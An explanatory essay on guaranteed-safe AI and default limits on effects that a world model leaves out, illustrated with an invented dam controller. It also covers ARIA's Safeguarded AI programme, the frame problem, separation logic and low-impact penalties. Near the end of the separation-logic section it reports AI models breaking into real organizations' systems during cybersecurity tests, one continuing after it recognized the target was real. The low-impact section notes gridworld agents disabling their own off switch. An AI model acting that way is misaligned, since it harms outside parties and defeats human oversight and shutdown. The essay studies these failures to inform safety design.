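# Default limits on effects outside the world model in guaranteed-safe AI

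## What a guaranteed-safe AI system proves, and what its world model leaves out

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Developers of advanced AI now judge safety mostly by testing. They put a large set of questions to a model, or ask skilled users to provoke it, and release it if they find few enough problems. Tests can expose faults but give little reason to conclude that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family and called for proof instead. The developer writes a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, uses the terms of that description to specify which effects are acceptable, and then proves that the system keeps to them, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

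A safety proof covers only what the world model describes. No one will write down everything in a river or a hospital, and a system can damage what was left out without breaking any rule its developers stated. One response is to add a default constraint, a limit that applies to whatever the specification does not address unless someone makes an exception. The constraint might require the system to keep the world close to some earlier state, act only as a trusted operator would have, affect only what someone has cleared, or leave a margin for error. Researchers have not agreed on one default, and several candidates come from older work on side effects and robust decision-making.

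### The three components

The world model predicts what would happen if the system produced a given output. Without one, a developer can verify only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, but most of what people want from a safe system concerns outcomes. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in terms of the model's variables. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

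In an appendix Dalrymple and colleagues put this formally. Let A be a set of actions, S a set of world states and O a set of observations. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) for its subsets. The definition then has four parts:

- A policy π, which is the AI system itself, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
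- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The set may hold a single distribution, or several (a credal set) where the developers cannot justify choosing one.
- A safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] gives a number to each pairing of a policy with a world model, where Π and M are the sets of all policies and all models.
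- A verifier V<sub>ψ</sub> : Π × M → P([0, 1]) computes or estimates that number, and may return a range.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩, provided that V<sub>ψ</sub>(π, m) falls in some permissible set. Suppose ψ is the probability of a year without an accident and regulators require at least 0.999. The system qualifies if the verifier returns the range 0.9995 to 1, but not if it returns 0.99 to 1, even though the true probability may meet the requirement.

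The verifier does not have to produce a classical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. At every level, though, the result concerns π and m. If two policies lead to the same states in S and differ only in their effects outside S, a specification about those states gives both the same score.

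### Relevance to the specification

The main text sets three criteria. The specification must encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the model. The model must cover all potential future effects that are "relevant to the safety specification". The formal definition in the appendix omits this third criterion and sets no other condition on how much of the world the model m must cover.

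Under that wording, what belongs in the model depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the model need not be "complete", that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use, and that the model need not predict arbitrary properties of the world. This is practical, since a more abstract model can make verification more tractable and nobody could build a model of everything. But if the people who write a specification forget something, the modelers may properly leave it out too, and it then appears in neither of the documents that an auditor would read.

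A fuller specification narrows the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, and their highest level, level 7, encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. The relevance criterion would then cover everything anyone cares about, but nobody has such a specification. Level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize, is a more realistic picture of industrial control, where engineers already write safety specifications routinely.

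### The dam example

An invented case shows what can go wrong, and it will serve as a test for every default constraint discussed below. A controller sets the hourly water releases from a dam. Its world model has three variables: reservoir level, power revenue, and flood risk in one town. The model leaves out a fishery downstream. The specification limits the flood risk.

The dam's previous human operator released about 10 units of water an hour, always between 8 and 12. The controller finds a more profitable schedule that releases 2 units an hour for 18 hours of the day and 34 units an hour for the other 6. The daily total is 240 units, so the mean is still 10 an hour. The schedule meets the flood specification and the verifier certifies it, but it ruins the fishery.

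| | Old operator | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly release | about 10 units, always 8 to 12 | 2 units for 18 hours, 34 units for 6 hours |
| Daily mean | about 10 units an hour | 10 units an hour |
| Flood specification | met | met |
| Fishery | survives | ruined |

None of the three components has failed. The model may be exactly right about the reservoir, the revenue and the town, and the proof may be correct. The system also satisfies the third criterion, because the fishery is irrelevant to a specification about floods.

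Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. But this bound covers only what is in the specification. At the dam, the specification is about floods, so the fish would still die even if ε were zero and the controller met the specification.

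They also reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, but an omission is hardly explicit. An auditor who disputes the inflow forecast can point to the line that contains it, but no line mentions the fishery, so the auditor has to think of it unprompted.

Anyone who has thought of the fishery should add it to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticizing proposed ones and generating cases where two candidates conflict. This would probably catch many omissions, quite possibly including the fishery. A default constraint is meant for the omissions that remain. For instance, a rule that kept every release between 8 and 12 units would have blocked the new schedule without mentioning fish, but it would also have blocked every harmless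 schedule outside that range.

### Where the 2024 paper turns to caution

Dalrymple and colleagues call for conservatism in two places. The first is their third criterion, under which the model should, if feasible, overapproximate the relevant effects by allowing for more behavior than the real world will show. This protects against error in the variables the model includes, but not against leaving variables out. A dam model with no variable for fish will miss the dam's effects on fish, even if it allows for very wide swings in rainfall.

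The second is in Dalrymple and colleagues' discussion of specifications, where they describe "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but which many safe systems would fail. Their example is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world, or to find out anything about it. This comes close to a default constraint, because it covers the fishery without naming it. Read literally, it would also forbid running a dam, because that requires influencing a river. They cite earlier work on such requirements and note that these bring challenges of their own, but they do not say which parts of the world a working controller may affect, or how much it may change them.

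Their proposed definition of harm also relies on a "default utility" that it does not specify. In the appendix on causal models, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below this default, and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The default represents what is normal in the situation, and the definition takes it as given, along with the model. To apply the definition to the fishery, someone would first have to include the state of the fishery in the outcome and then decide how many fish are normal. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that using it in a complex model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

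They also suggest protecting systems already in operation with a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate and a trustworthy backup system that takes over if the monitor finds any. This is a sensible precaution against surprises in the reservoir. At the dam, however, every reading agrees with the model, so a monitor that compares the two would not raise an alarm.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

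The largest attempt covered here to turn these ideas into working tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of the position paper, was its first director. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The work was planned in three areas: building languages and software for models, specifications and proofs; training AI to write the models and find the proofs; and testing the results in fields such as electricity grids and supply chains. ARIA (2024) opened the first area with a £3.5m call, and in April 2025 the University of Oxford reported that nine teams were working on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first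 AI*, 2025).

ARIA then stopped the selection for its main machine-learning award and decided to widen the toolkit instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably not have picked a winner for the award. ARIA later dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, Dalrymple is now a technical adviser and Nora Ammann is the director.

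The second version of the thesis dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18m earmarked for machine learning into tooling. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. At that date, ARIA had committed all the tooling money but still had some applications money to allocate. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

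For applications, ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to the code on Android devices. A £20m cybersecurity call, listed in ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, takes applications on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team and a next cut-off of 31 October 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows some theory projects as active, including Alessandro Abate's on the formal certification of AI agents, and others as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning-theoretic AI safety. The existing cyber-physical projects are running to their scheduled end. New money no longer goes to controllers like the one at the dam, although Ammann lists water operations among possible later applications.

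Both theses address model error. Dalrymple wanted a framework that could express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability, because some spaces of possibilities have no natural way to measure likelihood. He also wanted teams of people to audit the models, monitors to detect mismatches between model and environment, and a backup policy with stronger guarantees for when verification fails. Ammann keeps both kinds of uncertainty, as well as the audits and the monitoring. She expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools that alert auditors to hidden assumptions.

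They offer much less on effects outside the model. Dalrymple described the gatekeeper's model as covering the "task-relevant aspects" of the world, which at the dam would probably mean water, power and floods. Elsewhere in the same thesis he hoped for models of "all the causal pathways" by which a deployment may cause harm, which would have to include the fishery. He did not explain how anyone would know that the list was complete. His criteria for choosing applications reduce the danger somewhat, since they favor fields that scientists understand and can measure. He and Ammann both give examples of specifications that compare harm under the AI with the harm that would have occurred had it done nothing. The comparison is useful, but it applies only to kinds of harm that someone has already defined, and neither thesis includes a default constraint for other kinds.

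The difficulty may be smaller in cybersecurity, because people write software and can describe it far more completely than a river. But even a description of software leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues point to formally verified systems that attackers have broken by tampering with the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

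## Two ways a variable can be missing: as a cause and as something that can be harmed

The dam's world model has no variable for the fishery or for many other things, including the snow on the mountains above the reservoir. Suppose the model forecasts an inflow of 10 units an hour, equal to the mean release, but a warm spell melts the snow and 16 units an hour arrive instead. After a day, the reservoir holds 144 units more than forecast. The town may flood, even though the verifier certified that the risk was low.

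Snowmelt is an unmodeled influence, because it acts on a variable that the model contains. The loss of the fishery is an unmodeled harm, because the controller damages something that the model leaves out. Snowmelt makes a forecast false, so an engineer who compares the forecast with the water gauge will notice it, perhaps in time. That comparison won't reveal the loss of the fishery, because the loss doesn't make any forecast false.

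The same variable can be missing in both ways. Suppose the surges of 34 units an hour erode the riverbank below the dam. The farmer who owns the bank loses land, which is a harm. The soil settles on the riverbed beside the town and raises the water there, so the same release is now more likely to cause a flood, which is an influence. An uncertainty margin on the flood forecast might protect the town, but it would not restore the farmer's land.

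### What a sound abstraction preserves

A model can leave things out and still support a valid guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the condition in a note, under the name "sound abstraction". The real world has a state space X and dynamics f : X → ΔX, which give a probability distribution over the next state. An abstraction of it has three parts: a simpler state space A, a relation a : X → P(A) that links each real state to the abstract states describing it, and dynamics g : A → ΔA. The abstraction is sound if

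f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Composition runs from left to right here, so f ∘ a means "let the world take a step, then describe the result", and a ∘ g means "describe the world, then let the model take a step". The symbol ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side allows everything the left side produces.

The reservoir gives a simplified example, with ranges in place of probabilities. It holds 500 units, the controller releases 10 in the next hour, and 16 flow in from melting snow, so the real level becomes 506. The model's description of the state leaves out the snow. If the model allows for any inflow between 5 and 20 units, it predicts a range of 495 to 510, which includes 506. If it allows only for 8 to 12, it predicts 498 to 502, which does not include the real level. A sound model's range must include the real outcome from every real state, not just this one.

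The guarantee then carries over by induction. The model's description fits the real reservoir at the start, and after each step the real level is still among those the model allows. So if no run of the model crosses the flood line, the real reservoir does not cross it either. The model needs no variable for snow, provided its range is wide enough to cover the effects of snow.

Soundness does not protect the fishery, because both sides of the condition are descriptions in A, and A does not represent the fish. In the extreme case, a model with a single state that always leads back to itself is a sound abstraction of every possible world, but nobody can prove anything useful with it.

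Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Such a proof would not add the missing fishery to the model. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, no one could learn from the laws of physics alone whether there are fish below a particular dam.

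### The two-worlds argument

The limit on specifications follows from the formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system. For example, two rivers could have identical dams, rainfall and towns. One has a fishery below its dam, and the other has had nothing living in it since mine waste killed everything a century ago.

1. The model contains only reservoir level, power revenue and flood risk, so the developers write the same model m for both rivers.
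2. The controller observes only modeled variables. The same policy π therefore receives the same readings on both rivers and releases the same water, and the modeled variables follow the same course.
3. The specification ψ is a function of π and m. Since these are the same for both rivers, ψ(π, m) is the same number, and the verifier has no basis for telling the rivers apart.
4. The new schedule ruins a fishery on the living river and harms nothing on the dead one.
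5. A test that detected the harm would have to give different answers for the two rivers. A specification written in the modeled variables gives the same answer for both.

The rivers would still get the same result under a much stricter flood limit, or if the specification were applied to the recorded course of the modeled variables instead of the forecast. Nothing leads the controller to spare the fish either, and under some conditions, optimizing a few attributes provably depletes the neglected ones.

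A specification can rule out the schedule on both rivers, as a default constraint does. This protects the fishery on the living river, but the operator loses a harmless profit on the dead one. An operator who wants that profit has to find out whether there are fish, and the model then needs a variable for them.

A specification learned from data doesn't solve this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues allow neural networks to represent human concepts at level 4 of their ranking of specifications. A network trained to recognize ecological damage can't detect it from three numbers about water, money and floods. It might if it also had images from a camera over the river, but then the observations would include the fishery.

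They also mention defining harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. This is more promising, since wise judges would probably ask what lives in the river. But if the model doesn't contain the answer, the judges must guess or refuse approval, and a rule to refuse whenever nobody knows is itself a default constraint.

The weakest step is the claim that the modeled variables follow the same course. Suppose the fishery's owners sue and a court orders a higher minimum flow. Revenue then falls only on the living river, which gives the operator a reason to re-examine the model, but by then the fish are dead. This kind of correction also depends on someone being able to contest the harm, and wild fish that nobody owns have no owner to sue on their behalf.

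### What a default has to add

To protect life in the river without naming fish, a default constraint needs something that is missing from a specification about water levels, revenue and floods. Any of the following can supply it, and a developer may combine them.

- A modeled variable through which the harm must pass. The dam affects the fish mainly through the water it releases, so the developer can add the hourly flow below the dam to the model and limit that. Nobody has to think of fish, but somebody has to be right about the path. Water from the bottom of a reservoir is often colder than water from the top, and cold water at the usual rate could still kill fish.
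- An assumed bound on how strongly modeled changes affect unmodeled things. If each unit of departure from the usual 10 costs the river at most 1% of its fish, then releases within 2 units of the usual rate cost at most 2%. The figure of 1% has to come from outside the model. It may also be badly wrong, because rivers have thresholds: the fish might all survive at 5 units an hour and all die at 2, when the spawning beds dry out.
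- A restriction on the system's actions, such as the rule that keeps every release between 8 and 12 units. A verifier can check this rule without any world model, since it concerns only the controller's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at level 5, the top of their ranking of world models. The rule about releases does hold in every world. That it protects the fishery is a fact about this river, which has lived with such releases for years.

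At the dam, a limit on releases is nearly the same as a limit on flow, because the controller only releases water. The two limits would differ more if the controller could also sign contracts or send instructions to other dams.

### The frame problem

All of these additions assume that the rest of the world will stay as it is. Logicians needed a similar assumption when they tried to write down the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the difficulty to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969 and illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. Using classical logic, we can prove from these rules that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility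 that moving it changed its color.

One remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action does not change. Since most actions leave most properties alone, M actions and N properties need almost M × N axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers instead wanted a single rule, the "common sense law of inertia", which says that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object usually leaves its color unchanged, but not if it is moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because new premises never cancel old conclusions. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

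The law of inertia is also a default, but it is a belief about what will happen, whereas a default constraint is an order about what the controller may do. The two are easy to confuse. Nobody has told the dam's controller to leave the fishery alone, but a reader who finds no effect on any fishery in the dam's model may conclude that there will be none.

Philosophers took the frame problem further, and two of their points apply here, the first about relevance. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates only the facts its goal involves, it will record the cup's new location but miss that a spoon in the cup has moved too. Telling the robot to track everything relevant doesn't help much, because what is relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know different things from one cleaning the cupboard. Dalrymple and colleagues' relevance criterion for world models has the same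 weakness.

The other point comes from Jerry Fodor, who asked what "most things don't change" means. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The law of inertia is reasonable only for a sensible choice of objects and properties, and we can't derive that choice from logic alone. An order to change as little as possible depends on the same choice. A list of variables that includes fridgeons makes a trivial act count as a vast change, while a list of only three variables that omits a fishery makes its death count as no change.

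### A proof that nothing else changes

For computer programs, people can prove that nothing outside a given list changes, a claim that is very hard to defend for a river. In some verification languages, a programmer attaches a "modifies" clause to a procedure, listing the memory that the procedure may change. The verifier checks every write against the list, so the rest of the program can rely on all other memory staying the same.

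Separation logic, a system for reasoning about programs that Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed, reaches the same result without a separate list. Its central rule is the frame rule, which they named after the frame problem. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, uses a two-line program that links two memory cells in a ring. Here it is with both cells at 0 to begin with, and with a description of memory before and after each line:

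```
{x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0}
[x] = y
{x ↦ y * y ↦ 0}
[y] = x
{x ↦ y * y ↦ x}
```

The variables x and y hold the addresses of the cells, say 10 and 42. The formula `x ↦ 0` means that the cell at address x contains 0, and `[x] = y` stores the value of y in that cell. The star means "and separately", so the formulas on either side describe different cells. The first line puts 42 in cell 10, and the second puts 10 in cell 42.

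The basic axiom for a write describes a single cell. For the first line it gives `{x ↦ 0} [x] = y {x ↦ y}`, with no mention of the other cell. The frame rule supplies the rest. Let P describe the memory that a program C needs, Q the same memory afterwards, and R any separate memory. Then:

```
from    {P} C {Q}
infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

The rule applies as long as C does not assign a new value to any variable that R uses. Taking `y ↦ 0` as R completes the proof of the first line, and taking `x ↦ y` completes the second. If a third cell, z, also contains 0, applying the rule again with `z ↦ 0` as R proves that z still contains 0 at the end. The same method would work for a million other cells. The star is essential because, with an ordinary "and", z might be another name for cell 10, and the first line would then change its contents.

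O'Hearn sums up the principle in the sentence "The value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged." A proof of `{P} C {Q}` must establish this by showing that C never touches memory outside P, apart from cells that it allocates itself. Separation logic thus protects everything that nobody listed, and a verifier enforces that protection, as one would want from a default constraint. It also works on large programs. Facebook's Infer tool, which grew out of this research, catches thousands of bugs each month before the code reaches users.

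The proof works because people invented computer memory, and the definition of the programming language fixes which variables and cells exist and that a write changes only one cell. Nobody has a complete inventory of a river, and opening a gate releases water that reaches everything downstream. To use the frame rule at the dam, an engineer would have to write `reservoir * fishery`, which is false because the same water runs through both.

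Even a proof about memory holds only relative to a model of the memory. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attacks on verified systems, including Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows, although no instruction wrote to them. They favor building up from simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, with physics-based proofs that each part meets its specification and reveals any tampering. This seems a reasonable hope for chips, whose designers try hard to keep one cell from disturbing the next, but nobody designed rivers to keep their parts from affecting each other.

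Engineers can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The tests asked a model to attack fictional targets, and the instructions said it had no internet access. The machines were connected, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise, although one continued after recognizing that its target was real. No one had claimed a mathematical guarantee for these tests, but a proof based on the designers' description would have missed the same harm, because the description included no outside organizations. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed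 141,006 test runs, and the two organizations it had reached had not noticed anything.

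## Keeping the world close to a baseline: which baseline, and how distance is measured

A low-impact constraint requires a system to do its job without changing the rest of the world by more than a stated amount. It appeals to developers who cannot list every harm in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the usual argument that the world already suits people fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

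To write such a constraint down, a developer makes three choices:

- The baseline is the state or course of events with which the developer compares the system's effects.
- The deviation measure, d, is a formula for the distance between an outcome and the baseline.
- The threshold, τ, is the largest distance that the developer allows.

The constraint is then d ≤ τ. The rule that keeps every release at the dam between 8 and 12 units has this form. The baseline is 10 units an hour, d is how far the actual release is from 10, and the threshold τ is 2.

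### Penalties and hard limits

Most research on low impact uses a penalty instead of a threshold. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β · d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>)

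Here r is the reward for taking action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>, s′ is the baseline state, and β is the penalty for each unit of deviation.

They chose a penalty because a fixed rule can forbid the task itself. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against making the starting state unreachable forbids omelettes, however large the reward. With a penalty, the agent can weigh the effect against the reward. For a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase is larger than the reward gained from a shortcut, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

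But an agent can still choose a harmful deviation if the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the new schedule at the dam earns an extra 1,000 a day and deviates from the baseline by 12. At β = 50 the penalty is 600, so the controller adopts the schedule. At β = 100 the penalty is 1,200, so the controller keeps to the old releases until higher electricity prices push the extra profit above 1,200. A hard limit of 2 on the deviation blocks the schedule however high electricity prices rise.

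A hard limit also suits a verifier better than a penalty does. The verifier can try to prove that d ≤ τ in every run the world model allows, or put an upper bound on the probability of a breach. A proof that the controller maximizes reward minus penalty does not limit the deviation by itself, but it does if the reward is also bounded. Let B be the most by which any policy's reward can exceed that of the baseline behavior, which incurs no penalty. A policy that maximizes the total must do at least as well as the baseline behavior, so its penalty is at most B and its deviation at most B/β. With B = 1,000 and β = 500, the deviation cannot exceed 2. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) asked for a bounded reward for much the same reason, because without a bound, a large enough gain could justify any impact. Trained systems are only approximate maximizers, so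 a careful developer would still check the deviation itself.

Choosing β is awkward too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that every β corresponds to some implied hard constraint, as a Lagrange multiplier does in optimization. The designer doesn't see that constraint. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. If the dam's controller had only the two schedules to choose from, it would switch abruptly from one to the other at about β = 83.

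### Starting state, inaction and the operator's practice

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the system started work, but this causes trouble wherever other people are changing things too. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld, a toy world where an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so with two of the three deviation measures in the study, the agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent blocks changes that others make.

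The same could happen at the dam. If a village upstream begins to draw 3 units an hour, the inflow falls from 10 to 7. To hold the reservoir at its starting level, the controller must then cut its releases to 7, less than the river below has ever received. If the controller also operated the village's intake, it could instead hold the level by shutting off the village's water.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the course of events that would have followed if the system had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway would probably crash. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem, which has to be solved before impact penalties can be used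 for such tasks.

A dam needs continuous control, and inaction means leaving its gates as they are. If the gates release 10 units of water an hour and snowmelt raises the inflow to 16, the reservoir gains 6 units an hour. With room for 180 more units, it overflows after 30 hours and the town floods. The inaction baseline therefore includes the flood, and opening the gates to prevent it counts as an impact. The flood specification requires the controller to open the gates but the default forbids it, so somebody has to write an exception.

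The inaction baseline also gives the agent an incentive to undo the good it was supposed to do, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second gridworld, a belt carries a vase toward a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so an agent that has rescued it and collected the points is penalized for every moment the vase stays whole. The agent learned to put the vase back on the belt. A dam controller whose reward for keeping the town dry ended with the storm would have a similar reason to flood the town afterwards.

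Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues borrow an example from later work by Krakovna, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. It ought to close the door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase. They argue that the agent should offset the effects of steps it takes along the way, but not the outcome the task is meant to achieve. To formalize this distinction, they suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and barring the agent from offsetting anything downstream of the goal. This works for tasks with a definite end, such as rescuing a vase, but they leave open how to handle tasks that never finish, such as running a dam.

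Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli removed offsetting with the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step but had still taken all its earlier actions. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, one with the latest action and one without it.

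At the dam, the stepwise baseline changes whenever the controller moves the gates. Once the controller has opened them to release 34 units, doing nothing means continuing to release 34. If the measure compares only the next hour's release, the new schedule deviates from the baseline twice a day, by 32 units each time, for an average of about 2.7 units an hour. A hard limit of 2 units on each step would block those jumps, but the controller could still raise the release from 10 to 34 in 12 hours without breaking the limit. A penalty would at least add up the steps. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If a car would crash whenever its driver did nothing, the baseline includes the crash, so an agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

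None of these baselines describes the fishery's normal conditions, which depend on somebody running the dam sensibly. Armstrong and Levinstein's version of inaction comes closer. They compare the world with one in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. To make this comparison precise, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. For many robots, this baseline would be nearly the same as doing nothing. At the dam, though, the previous operator would have kept the job and continued releasing between 8 and 12 units, so that practice becomes the baseline.

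That is the most sensible baseline for this dam, since it includes no avoidable flood and the fish have survived it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that hands every decision to a human, though the comparison is of how well the agent performs, not how much it changes the world. Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but note that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. At the dam, someone would have to work out from old logs what the operator would have done in each situation, including an inflow larger than any in the logs. The result is close to a limit on behavior itself, and it permits whatever damage the operator was already doing.

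### Measuring what the system can no longer undo

Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure is meant to penalize irreversible changes in proportion to how much they rule out. They start from reachability. For two states x and y,

R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>N<sub>π</sub>(x; y)</sup>]

where N<sub>π</sub>(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state that is 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

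A simple measure is then 1 − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>), the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. But this takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change. An agent that has already broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states S:

d(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0)

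Suppose a world has four states, all reachable from the baseline. With γ = 1, an action scores 1/4 if it leaves three states reachable and 3/4 if it leaves only one.

A third gridworld tests this. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in each gridworld for 10,000 episodes, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and scored the agents on a measure of the designer's real wishes, which the agents never saw. These are the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99:

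| Gridworld | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |
| Vase | keeps the vase safe | puts the vase back | keeps the vase safe |
| Box | avoids the corner | avoids the corner | avoids the corner |

The simple measure failed the box test with every baseline. Another experiment gave agents the option of disabling their own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages improvements.

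These results are good evidence that the choice of baseline matters, but weaker evidence that the method protects things nobody listed. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The operators of a real dam couldn't choose β this way, because they wouldn't have a score that already counts harm to the fish. The agents also had a perfect simulator of inaction, and computing the measure exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is infeasible in larger worlds. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

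A more basic limit is that relative reachability can't measure the loss of anything the model leaves out, as the dam example shows. Under the new schedule, the reservoir gains 8 units an hour for 18 hours and loses 24 an hour for 6, so it rises by 144 units and falls by 144. After a day, the controller can still reach every water level it could have reached before. With γ = 1, relative reachability over reservoir levels is therefore 0. No later release can bring back dead fish, but this loss isn't counted because the model has no states that represent fish.

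### Daily means and hourly releases

The obvious fix is to measure the river instead of the reservoir. Suppose the developer adds the flow below the dam to the model, takes the operator's usual 10 units an hour as the baseline, and sets a threshold of 2. The result then depends on the period over which the developer averages the flow.

The daily mean under the new schedule is 10, so the deviation is 0 and the schedule passes. Hour by hour, the release is 8 units too low for 18 hours and 24 units too high for 6. The mean absolute deviation is

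(18 × 8 + 6 × 24) / 24 = 12

which is more than the entire normal release, so the schedule fails. Here are the results for other averaging periods, if each cycle begins with the low hours:

| Averaging period | Averages over one day | Mean absolute deviation from 10 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 | 0 | passes |
| 12 hours | 2 and 18 | 8 | fails |
| 6 hours | 2, 2, 2 and 34 | 12 | fails |
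| 1 hour | 2 (18 times) and 34 (6 times) | 12 | fails |

Every row has the same baseline, threshold and water. The fish would die whether a verifier proved the first row or the last, and it could prove either one equally rigorously.

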